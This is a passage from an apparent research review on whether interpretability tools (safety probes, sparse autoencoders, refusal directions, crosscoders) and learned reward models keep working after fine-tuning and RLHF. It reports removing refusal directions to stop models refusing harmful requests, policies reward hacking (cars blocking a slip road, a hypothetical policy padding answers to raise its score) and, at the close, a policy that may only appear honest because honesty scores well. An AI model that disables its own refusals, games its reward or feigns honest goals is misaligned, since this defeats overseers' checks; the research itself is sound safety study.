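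A causal result may also depend on how the question is asked. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed the activations that encode an object's position in ten vision-language models. The changes affected the answer only from the middle layers onwards. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning in text suppressed the immediate effect in most of the models, while prompts that directed the models to the picture preserved it. This is another reason to test a product with its actual instructions.

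## Do probes and feature dictionaries from a base model still work after fine-tuning and RLHF?

Several groups have fitted probes or sparse autoencoders on a base language model and tested them after the model was trained further into an assistant or a reasoning model. How well these tools still work depends on the property being measured and where in the prompt the researcher measures it. As with image encoders, much of the old representation may survive further training, but in different coordinates.

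### A detector for harmful requests

Tsatsos ran the most direct test of probe transfer, on two successors of each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. DeepSeek made one successor by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger reasoning model, R1. The base model's developer made the other by instruction tuning, which included RLHF for Llama-3.1-8B.

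The probes had to separate unsafe from safe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe half deliberately contains alarming words. For example, it contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt they had not been fitted on, and applied the base model's probe to the successors unchanged. The table gives the AUC, which is how often the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

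| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Base probe on instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

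The transferred probe's AUC on the successor models differed from its AUC on the base model by only −0.011 to +0.027. But the *safety direction*, which runs from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, rotated by 30 to 35 degrees under distillation and 17 to 34 degrees under instruction tuning. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

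Probes trained on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred probes in all eight cases. They also scored higher than the base probes did on the base models, so the successors evidently separate the two kinds of prompt a little more cleanly. A transferred probe could therefore match its old score while missing some of the separation available in the successor.

Tsatsos repeated the test with probes fitted only on XSTest and prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Moving the probes from the base models to the instruction-tuned ones changed the AUC by between −0.015 and +0.053. On two of the instruction-tuned models, however, a probe fitted on the model itself scored about 0.06 higher than the transferred one, so refitting would have been worthwhile.

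The experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning on its own. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone, but this training had barely changed the activations. The cosine between their activations and the base model's for the same prompt was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002, as one would expect from a nearly identical model. More extensive reinforcement learning might change the activations much more.

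### Why a 30-degree rotation costs so little

Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that their means are d′σ apart. The quantity d′ measures how well the probe separates the classes. Subtract the score of a random safe prompt from that of a random unsafe one. The difference has mean d′σ and standard deviation √2 σ, so the probability that it is positive is

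AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At d′ = 3, the AUC is about 0.983.

Suppose further training rotates the line between the class centres by an angle θ away from the probe's direction. If each class has the same spread in every direction, the spread of scores within each class stays the same, but the distance between the mean scores shrinks to d′σ cos θ. For 30 degrees the cosine is 0.866, so d′ falls by 13%, from 3 to 2.6, while the AUC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967.

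The separation shrinks with the cosine of the rotation angle, so small rotations have little effect. A rotation of 17 degrees reduces the separation by 4%, 35 degrees by 18%, and 60 degrees by half. At 90 degrees, the probe performs at chance. The AUC also drops more when it starts lower. For Llama's distilled successor, a probe trained on the model itself has an AUC of 0.930 and the rotation is 35 degrees, so the transferred probe's predicted AUC is 0.886.

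The measured value was 0.897, and transferred probes in the other distilled models also lost less than the formula predicts. They kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by each model's own probe, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines. This is probably because a probe's weights don't point exactly along the safety direction. Fitting tends to give little weight to directions in which prompts vary for unrelated reasons, so rotation into those directions hardly affects the score. Tsatsos treats the finding as exploratory because it rests on four models and the instruction-tuned successors showed no consistent pattern.

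The headline changes are even smaller because they compare the transferred probe's score with its earlier score on the base model. On Llama's distilled successor, the transferred probe scores 0.033 lower than a probe trained on that successor, but only 0.011 lower than it did on the base model.

### A steady AUC can hide more false alarms

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but a working filter also needs a threshold. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

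On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts, even though their AUC had hardly changed. Distillation had probably raised the scores for toxic and benign prompts together. An auditor who checked only the AUC would approve a transferred probe that blocks many more legitimate requests. Choosing a new threshold would fix this problem, but it requires labelled prompts from the new model.

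Tsatsos also fitted classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best of them, which used short sequences of letters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, and for Llama the difference was only 0.03. This matters for transfer because a text classifier works equally well whatever model it protects. To the extent that a probe responds to alarming words, its success on a successor model is unsurprising, because the successor still has to represent those words.

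Changing the prompts hurt the base probes' performance far more than changing the model. Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered their AUC by 0.09 to 0.24, while moving to a successor model never lowered it by more than 0.015. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. For an auditor, a change in prompts may therefore be a bigger problem than the next version of the model.

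### Facts and truth carry over better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several properties on the same models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They first used activation patching to locate factual knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one token and layer with those from the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". Then they measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

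The activations that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token in both the base and post-trained versions. Across seven datasets, the maps of where activations mattered in Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions had a correlation of at least 0.98. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which made unimportant positions match automatically. Single positions still differed by up to half of the scale.

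Du and colleagues also swapped activations between the base and post-trained models. Inserting the base model's activations into the post-trained model almost always had the intended effect, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts remain usable after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones that do not work in the base model.

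The truthfulness direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. It was used as a probe, fitted on five datasets and tested on a sixth. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points below and 3.8 points above the tuned model's own probe. Adding or subtracting the direction also steered the tuned model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 means full confidence in the opposite answer, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90, and the tuned model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

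The results for refusal were quite different. The researchers compared activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction in each version of the model. They then removed each direction from the post-trained model's activations on harmful requests, which should stop it refusing, or added the direction on harmless requests, which should make it refuse. The table gives the percentage of responses that began with a refusal.

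| Post-trained model and test | No intervention | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, removed on harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, removed on harmful requests | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, removed on harmful requests | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added on harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, added on harmless requests | 2 | 75 | 9 |
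| Qwen1.5-0.5B, added on harmless requests | 3 | 68 | 27 |

The base model's refusal direction was nearly useless in Llama and Gemma. Du and colleagues also count Qwen as a failure, but removing this direction eliminated most of Qwen's refusals, so the result may depend on the model. Qwen was by far the smallest of the three, with half a billion weights.

The base model's direction may never have controlled refusal very well. The base Llama refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered this only to 17%. The direction may mostly have marked requests as harmful. The researchers also used different prompt templates for the base and instruction-tuned models, and took Llama's direction from the fourth-last token in the base model but from the last token in the instruction-tuned one. These choices may explain some of the very low cosine similarity between the two directions.

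Transfer from the tuned model to the base model seems to work better. Du and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that a refusal direction taken from an instruction-tuned model also works in its base model, but they give no figures of their own. This finding suggests that a base model can already turn the right signal into a refusal, and that post-training makes the model produce this signal reliably.

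The directions from two separately post-trained models had more in common. Du and colleagues took the refusal direction from a version of Llama that another team had fine-tuned from the same base model as Meta's instruction-tuned model. Removing this direction from Meta's model cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from zero to 98%.

Tsatsos compared harmful with harmless requests and found good transfer, while Du and colleagues made the same comparison and found mostly poor transfer. They tested different things. Tsatsos used a probe, which can show that a model still distinguishes harmful requests, while Du and colleagues used steering, which tests whether a direction controls the response. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt, whereas Du and colleagues measured them at the end of a chat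 template, just before the response.

### The text stays readable while the answer changes

Laubrock compared these positions in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on their activations separated the two well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries (AUCs of 0.83 and almost 1). The models' own answers were often close to chance, and some models ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average.

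Laubrock then applied each version's probe to the other version. At the tokens of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. A probe with a d′ of 2 has an AUC of 0.92, which would fall to 0.90 with a loss of 0.15 d′ and to 0.76 with a loss of 1 d′.

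Probes trained separately on each version of a model still worked at the last token, although in four of the six model families the post-trained version's probe did somewhat worse on at least one set of texts. Refitting a monitor at that position could therefore largely repair it.

The good transfer at the text is less certain than it looks. Probes on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries had mostly reached the highest d′ that the test could measure, so small losses would not have shown up. The chat messages are a more informative test, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled the activations using each version's own averages and spreads. This corrects for any stretching or shifting of individual coordinates, so it is an easier test than applying the old probe unchanged, as Tsatsos did.

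Activation patching supports the conclusion that post-training mainly changes the readout. In the Apertus model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the answers' d′ on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. When Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's mid-network activations for the question and answer cue with the base model's, d′ rose to 0.41. Replacing the activations for the text instead gave a d′ of −0.11. The text activations in lower layers accounted for part of the change in Apertus, but in another model, OLMo 2, the text activations had no effect at any layer.

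Post-training can also improve how a model uses a representation in its answers. In the Apertus base model, a probe perfectly separated true from false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but the model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88). After supervised fine-tuning, the answers reached the highest score the test could measure. Studying only the representation would have revealed no difference between the two versions.

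In this case, though, fine-tuning did change how OLMo 2 represents the statements. Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into layer 12 of the base model, and this produced 82% of the improvement. Good transfer at the text positions therefore isn't guaranteed either.

Post-training can change which kinds of input a probe generalizes to. Laubrock fitted a truth probe to each version of Apertus, base and fine-tuned, using simple positive statements, then tested it on negated statements in the same version. In the base model, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.43), while in the fine-tuned model it tended to score true ones higher (d′ = 3.05). An auditor who found that truth probes failed on negation in the base model therefore could not assume the same of the fine-tuned model.

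### Reusing a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes much more compute to train than a probe, so reusing one saves more. The usual test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. Tsatsos describes an early result by Kissane and colleagues (2024) for the chat version of Mistral-7B, where an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of this ability and one trained on the chat version preserved 99.01%. For the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

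Tsatsos also reports that Galichin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The base models' SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The features remained relevant but activated in different patterns, which the researchers call feature drift.

Feature drift can make a feature's label wrong, because researchers usually name features after the inputs that activate them. Suppose a feature responds to legal language in the base model and to any request for professional advice in the chat model. The SAE may still reconstruct the activations well, but "legal language" is now the wrong label. Good reconstruction justifies reusing the dictionary, but researchers still need to check its labels on the new model.

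In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B still work on the instruction-tuned version. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs on each version at six depths, then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model. At the five shallower layers, the two sets worked almost equally well.

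At layer 27, the deepest layer tested, the base model's SAE increased prediction error more than the other SAE did. The difference was especially large when the model was responding to instructions. This fits Laubrock's finding that probe transfer at the answer position gets worse with depth, although the two studies used very different kinds of model.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) found a single SAE feature in the base version of Gemma-2-2B that helped predict whether the model would write faulty code. They report that the feature remained effective after instruction tuning, but it was a weak predictor to begin with. It flagged 98.5% of the faulty programs, but its AUC was only about 0.6, so it must also have flagged most of the correct ones.

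### When an old feature looks new

Some researchers train one dictionary on both versions of a model to find out what fine-tuning added. This tool, called a *crosscoder*, describes each input with a single list of feature strengths but gives every feature two vectors, one for each version. If f is a feature's strength, the reconstructions are

base activations ≈ Σ f · d(base) + constant,

chat activations ≈ Σ f · d(chat) + constant.

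A feature that both versions use should have two vectors of substantial length. If d(base) is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and researchers have attributed such features to fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the standard training method makes many shared features look new. To keep the number of active features small, it penalises each one by

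f · (length of d(base) + length of d(chat)).

If a feature is weaker in the base model, keeping a short base vector may increase the penalty more than it reduces reconstruction error. Training then shrinks the vector to zero, even though the feature is still present in the base model's activations.

The penalty also doesn't prevent a shared feature from being split. Suppose the crosscoder replaces it with two features of the same strength, one with only a base vector and the other with only a chat vector. The total penalty stays the same, but the chat-only feature now looks like something that fine-tuning added, and the base-only feature looks like something it removed.

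Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in Gemma 2 2B. For each apparently new feature, they calculated how much of its chat vector best helped reconstruct each model's activations. A truly new feature should help with the chat model and hardly at all with the base model. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as unique to the chat model failed this test.

To fix this, the researchers used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per input on average. Splitting a shared feature now uses up two of these places, so training discourages it. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as new passed the test.

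To test whether the new features affect the output, they added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close its word predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. With the improved crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

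Even the improved crosscoder misses a good deal, since all its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that has begun to respond to different inputs. The second case is the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

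The standard crosscoder's error would lead an auditor to overestimate how much chat training changed the model. The auditor might then discard a base-model finding that was still valid, or credit chat training with a concept the model had already learned.

### Why the targets of safety training are the riskiest to carry over

The base model's representations of facts, of whether simple statements are true, and of a prompt's content mostly remain usable after post-training, because an assistant still needs them and post-training does little to reward changing them. Refusal is different because post-training directly rewards changing it. Base Llama also refuses only 21% of harmful requests, so it provides few examples of refusal to learn from.

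Laubrock showed experimentally how such direct training can affect an old probe. Every run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some runs added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. Laubrock then used separate newspaper articles to test how well authorship probes transferred between the base model and each fine-tuned model.

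Probes in the upper third of the network lost 0.22 d′ at the last token when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary conversations alone. They lost 2.09 when the training data included correctly labelled judgments, and 0.86 when the labels were random. They lost almost nothing at the tokens of the text. Training a model to make a particular judgment therefore did the most damage to probes for that judgment at the position where the model was about to answer.

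Refusal training has the same structure, although authorship isn't a safety property. The model is trained on many requests and learns to respond to some of them in a new way. By analogy, a probe that detects a harmful request from the user's words has a fair chance of still working after this training, but one that predicts whether the model is about to refuse probably needs refitting.

The chat format adds to the risk. Of the features that Minder and colleagues found only in the chat model, several concerned refusal, and 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those tokens alone closed at least as much of the gap between the two models as adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model. Tsatsos tested the instruction-tuned models on prompts without these tokens, so the good transfer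 result doesn't cover the format in which people normally use such models.

Refusal may work differently in two assistants built from the same base model. Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that how a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. The other team's version of Llama was similar enough to Meta's that removing its refusal direction from Meta's model stopped most refusals, but 36% remained, compared with 1% when Du and colleagues removed the Meta model's own direction.

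## Can a reward model be understood apart from the policy trained against it?

Refusal and other assistant behaviours come partly from RLHF, whose reward model is an attractive component to study alone. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that goals may be simpler than the means of achieving them, and expect this gap to widen as AI systems become more capable. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who can predict that a local friend will reach the airport but not which turns the friend will take. Understanding a reward model may not allow similar predictions about the policy's behaviour, because good policies have been trained with plainly wrong reward models, and some reward models that produced good policies have failed when used to train new ones.

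### What preferences leave open

Whether developers fit a reward model once or refit it as the policy changes, it usually learns from people's comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x with probability

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where r is the score and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula. Adding an amount c(x) to every score for prompt x therefore changes nothing, because

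[ r(x, y₁) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + c(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The amount can differ for every prompt. Suppose two reward models score the same four answers, and the second adds 5 to the score of every answer about medicine.

| Prompt | Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | Warm | 3 | 3 |
| Write a birthday message | Curt | 1 | 1 |
| What is a safe dose of this painkiller? | Accurate | 2 | 7 |
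| What is a safe dose of this painkiller? | Vague | 0 | 5 |

Both reward models predict that people will prefer the warm birthday message and the accurate medical answer each 88% of the time over its alternative, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. They fit any set of preferences equally well. But the first model scores the warm message above the accurate medical answer, while the second scores even the vague medical answer above the warm message. This difference doesn't show that the second model places more value on medical advice.

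Training the policy doesn't settle the matter either. With π₀ for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty on drifting from it, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Adding c(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The two reward models in the table would therefore produce the same ideal policy.

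Researchers should therefore compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. A probe that predicts raw scores across prompts might mostly be detecting c(x), which could reflect the prompt's topic or length and does not affect what the policy learns.

### Training a new policy on an old reward model

A *relearning test* freezes a learned reward model and trains a new policy on it from scratch. If the reward model captures the task, the new policy should learn the task too. Ibarz and colleagues ran a brief version of this test on Atari games in 2018. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied it in more depth.

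Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that should run forwards quickly without wasting effort. The true reward was known, so the researchers used it to generate artificial preferences between short clips of movement and to grade the finished policies. Each run cycled 50 times through collecting comparisons, updating the reward model and training the policy. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the policy trained for anywhere from 1 million to 8 million time steps, or about 20,000 to 160,000 between batches of comparisons.

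For each budget, McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new policies on each of the resulting frozen reward models. Larger budgets improved the original policies, which were trained alongside the reward models, but made the new policies worse. Judging the reward models by their original policies would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues think the clips used to train the reward model explain this. The comparisons covered poor, middling and good running with the small budget, but with the large one the original policy improved so much between batches that most clips showed good running. That left the reward model with little evidence about the transition from bad movement to good. This no longer mattered to the original policy, which could already run, but a new policy starts with random movements and needs guidance through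 that transition. The clips in the two datasets fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by adding the missing comparisons.

They found a different cause of failure in a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward model saw few examples from the outside room and its scores for that room were close to arbitrary. If the model gave one outside cell a very high score, a new policy could learn to go to that cell instead.

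Averaging five reward networks largely solved this problem. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With five, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks tended to make errors in different places, so the average had fewer extreme scores. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the benefit of averaging.

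The results from the two environments don't support a single rule. In a smaller grid, training the original policy for longer did not harm new policies, even though a standard measure of distance between the learned and true rewards got worse. McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in the grid with two rooms, so we don't know whether averaging would have helped in HalfCheetah. All these tasks have simple true rewards, and failures in large language models could have different causes.

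More recent work shows that some learned rewards do pass the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from preferences. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward was average speed, and the policy maximised it by having self-driving cars block a slip road so that other cars could not join the motorway. The researchers then collected preferences between this policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, corrected the reward, and repeated the process.

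Citing McKinney and colleagues, they checked whether the corrected rewards could train new policies from scratch. In all three simulations reported, which covered traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin doses for a diabetic patient, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance. Training them for longer than the original policies had been trained maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the insulin simulation, much longer training eventually made the policy worse.

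Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as were used to train policies during reward learning. The results of a relearning test apply to the amount of training it used, but a policy trained for longer may reach situations where the reward is wrong. The researchers retrained policies only on the corrected rewards, so their test doesn't establish whether correcting a written reward is safer than learning one from scratch.

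### A wrong reward that trains a good policy

A relearning test treats the reward model as a black box. Michaud and colleagues tried to find out what was inside reward models for small image-based environments. They trained the models on the true reward for each step of an expert's play, which should be easier to learn from than preferences.

In one environment, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in either the top left or bottom right corner of a grid. The correct reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function received pictures of the grid from before and after each move. Michaud and colleagues computed a *saliency map*, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. The function depended almost entirely on the second picture. This was suspicious because an agent that covers the goal also hides it, so only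 the first picture shows where the goal was.

They guessed that the function had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if it wasn't. They tested this on pictures that could not occur in the game. With no goal at all, the function output almost 1. With two goals and the agent covering one, it output almost 0, when the right answer was 1. With many goals, the output was negative. The function had learned the wrong rule, which happened to give the right answers in the original environment.

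But policies trained on the wrong rule did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. This was also true in a new environment with goals in both corners, where the learned function's outputs were always wrong. It gave about 0 when the agent covered a goal and slightly negative values otherwise, so the policy still learned to reach a goal because doing so scored higher.

Raw outputs can also change in more complicated ways without affecting the best policy. In a task with many steps, one can take any function Φ of the state and add

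γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. Over a whole sequence of moves, almost all of these terms cancel, because each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. A saliency map may therefore highlight something that strongly affects the reward for a single step but makes no difference to which policy is best.

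The wrong rule would still be dangerous in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The learned function would reward the agent for touching the object, though the true reward would be zero. Saliency maps and invented pictures helped them work out when the learned reward would fail, but only training a policy could show whether it failed in a given environment.

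They found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the displayed score. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the reward model relied on the ball instead. Hiding the score in Seaquest made the reward model's outputs much noisier, but a policy trained on those outputs still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. When the score was visible, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746 points, respectively. So the learned reward did no worse relative to the true reward without its most important input.

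### Reading the features of a language reward model

Reward models for language are much larger, and two research groups have used sparse autoencoders to look inside them. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with about 1 and 3 billion weights on 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They then looked for features that were active to different degrees in the preferred and rejected answers. If h⁺ is a feature's total activation over all the preferred answers with their prompts, and h⁻ the total for the rejected ones, the feature's score is

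(h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so activation on the prompt itself cancels in the numerator. This makes the method less likely to confuse a preference between answers with a difference between prompts.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and kept 32. To check that these features mattered, they used them to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels on those pairs (5% of the dataset) and trained a new reward model. The smaller model's accuracy on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing 5% of the labels at random left safety accuracy at 92.8%. The features therefore identified data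 that influenced what the reward model learned about safety.

The names of individual features are less certain. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as detecting content that engages in or promotes harm. But the feature's score was +0.59, meaning it was more active in the preferred answers, which were generally the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains why a request is dangerous.

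Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of features:

r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the last token of the answer, and wᵢ is its learned weight. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a Llama 3 model's activations and removed the layers above it. They then trained the weights wᵢ and the layers below the autoencoder on preferences, keeping the encoder frozen. Training the lower layers could have changed what activates each feature, but the researchers named the features afterwards, so the names describe the finished reward model. The largest version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3, so this structure doesn't necessarily make a reward model less accurate.

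One can calculate exactly how much each feature adds to a SARM score, but not all of it affects the policy. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight. If a user asks a maths question, almost every reasonable answer may activate it to a similar degree. It would then raise all the scores by about the same amount, like c(x), without favouring any one answer. Finding out what a feature encourages requires comparing its activation in different answers to the same prompt.

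Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. This raised the scores of preferred answers to safety questions and left the distribution of scores for all other answers largely unchanged. Those other answers included the rejected answers to the same questions, so the change probably widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers. But they also included answers to many unrelated questions, which could have hidden a change in the scores of the rejected ones.

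The features' names also depend on the texts used to choose them. GPT-4o named SARM's features from existing answers in a benchmark called RM-Bench, not from the answers of a policy trained on SARM's scores. It associated one feature, which has a positive weight, with communication, privacy and ethics. Yet one of the texts that activated this feature was only an offer to help with any other questions or requests. SARM computes its score at the end of the answer, so a policy might learn to raise the score by ending every answer with a similar offer. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy to test this. Shi and colleagues' main experiments also tested only reward models.

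Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how much it can matter whose answers a researcher uses to study a reward model. They trained one reward model on answers written by the policy it would later train, and another on answers from an existing dataset. They used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. The second reward model was more accurate on the dataset's answers (76.2% to 63.0%), but the first was more accurate on the policy's answers (66.0% to 58.7%). A researcher who tested them only on the dataset would have chosen the one that was worse at judging the policy's answers. Those answers also change during training, so even features that a researcher labels using the policy's first answers may behave differently later.

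### The same reward model has different effects on different policies

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one scoring 2 points higher than the other, and β is 1. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better answer by e², or about 7.4. A reference model that gives the better answer half the time becomes a policy that gives it 88% of the time, while one that gives it 1% of the time becomes a policy that gives it only 7% of the time. Both policies are optimal for the same reward model.

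Policies also learn at different speeds. Razin and colleagues measure how strongly a reward model distinguishes between the answers a policy is likely to write. This *reward variance* is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy. Adding c(x) doesn't change it, because both answers are for the same prompt. If the variance is low, nearly all the policy's answers get similar scores, which provides little signal for training. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

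Razin and colleagues prove that no single reward model is best for every starting policy, even among policies of equal initial quality. Their proof uses examples like a reward model that gives 1 to a single excellent answer and 0 to everything else. If a policy writes that answer 20% of the time, the variance of its reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If another policy writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.0001, and that policy may hardly improve. A different reward model that gives points for an answer the second policy often writes could train it much faster.

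The experiments agree with the theory. One reward model was made by compressing the scores of the stand-in for human judgement without changing their order. It ranked every pair of answers correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.111 for a policy with 2.8 billion weights. Another reward model ranked just 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. It improved the policy faster, as measured by the stand-in's original scores. This advantage applies to early training. With longer training, less accurate reward models stop helping sooner and can make the policy worse, because the policy learns to exploit their errors.

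Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model depended on the policy. High variance alone wasn't enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest real improvement. So a developer can't choose the right reward model from a benchmark that ranks them without reference to a policy.

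### What did the policy learn from its rewards?

Someone could know exactly which answers earn high scores, watch the policy learn to write them, and still be wrong about what the policy is trying to do. A policy might be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it has learned to do whatever scores well and honesty currently does. As long as the scores reward honesty, both policies behave the same way, so training can't distinguish between them.

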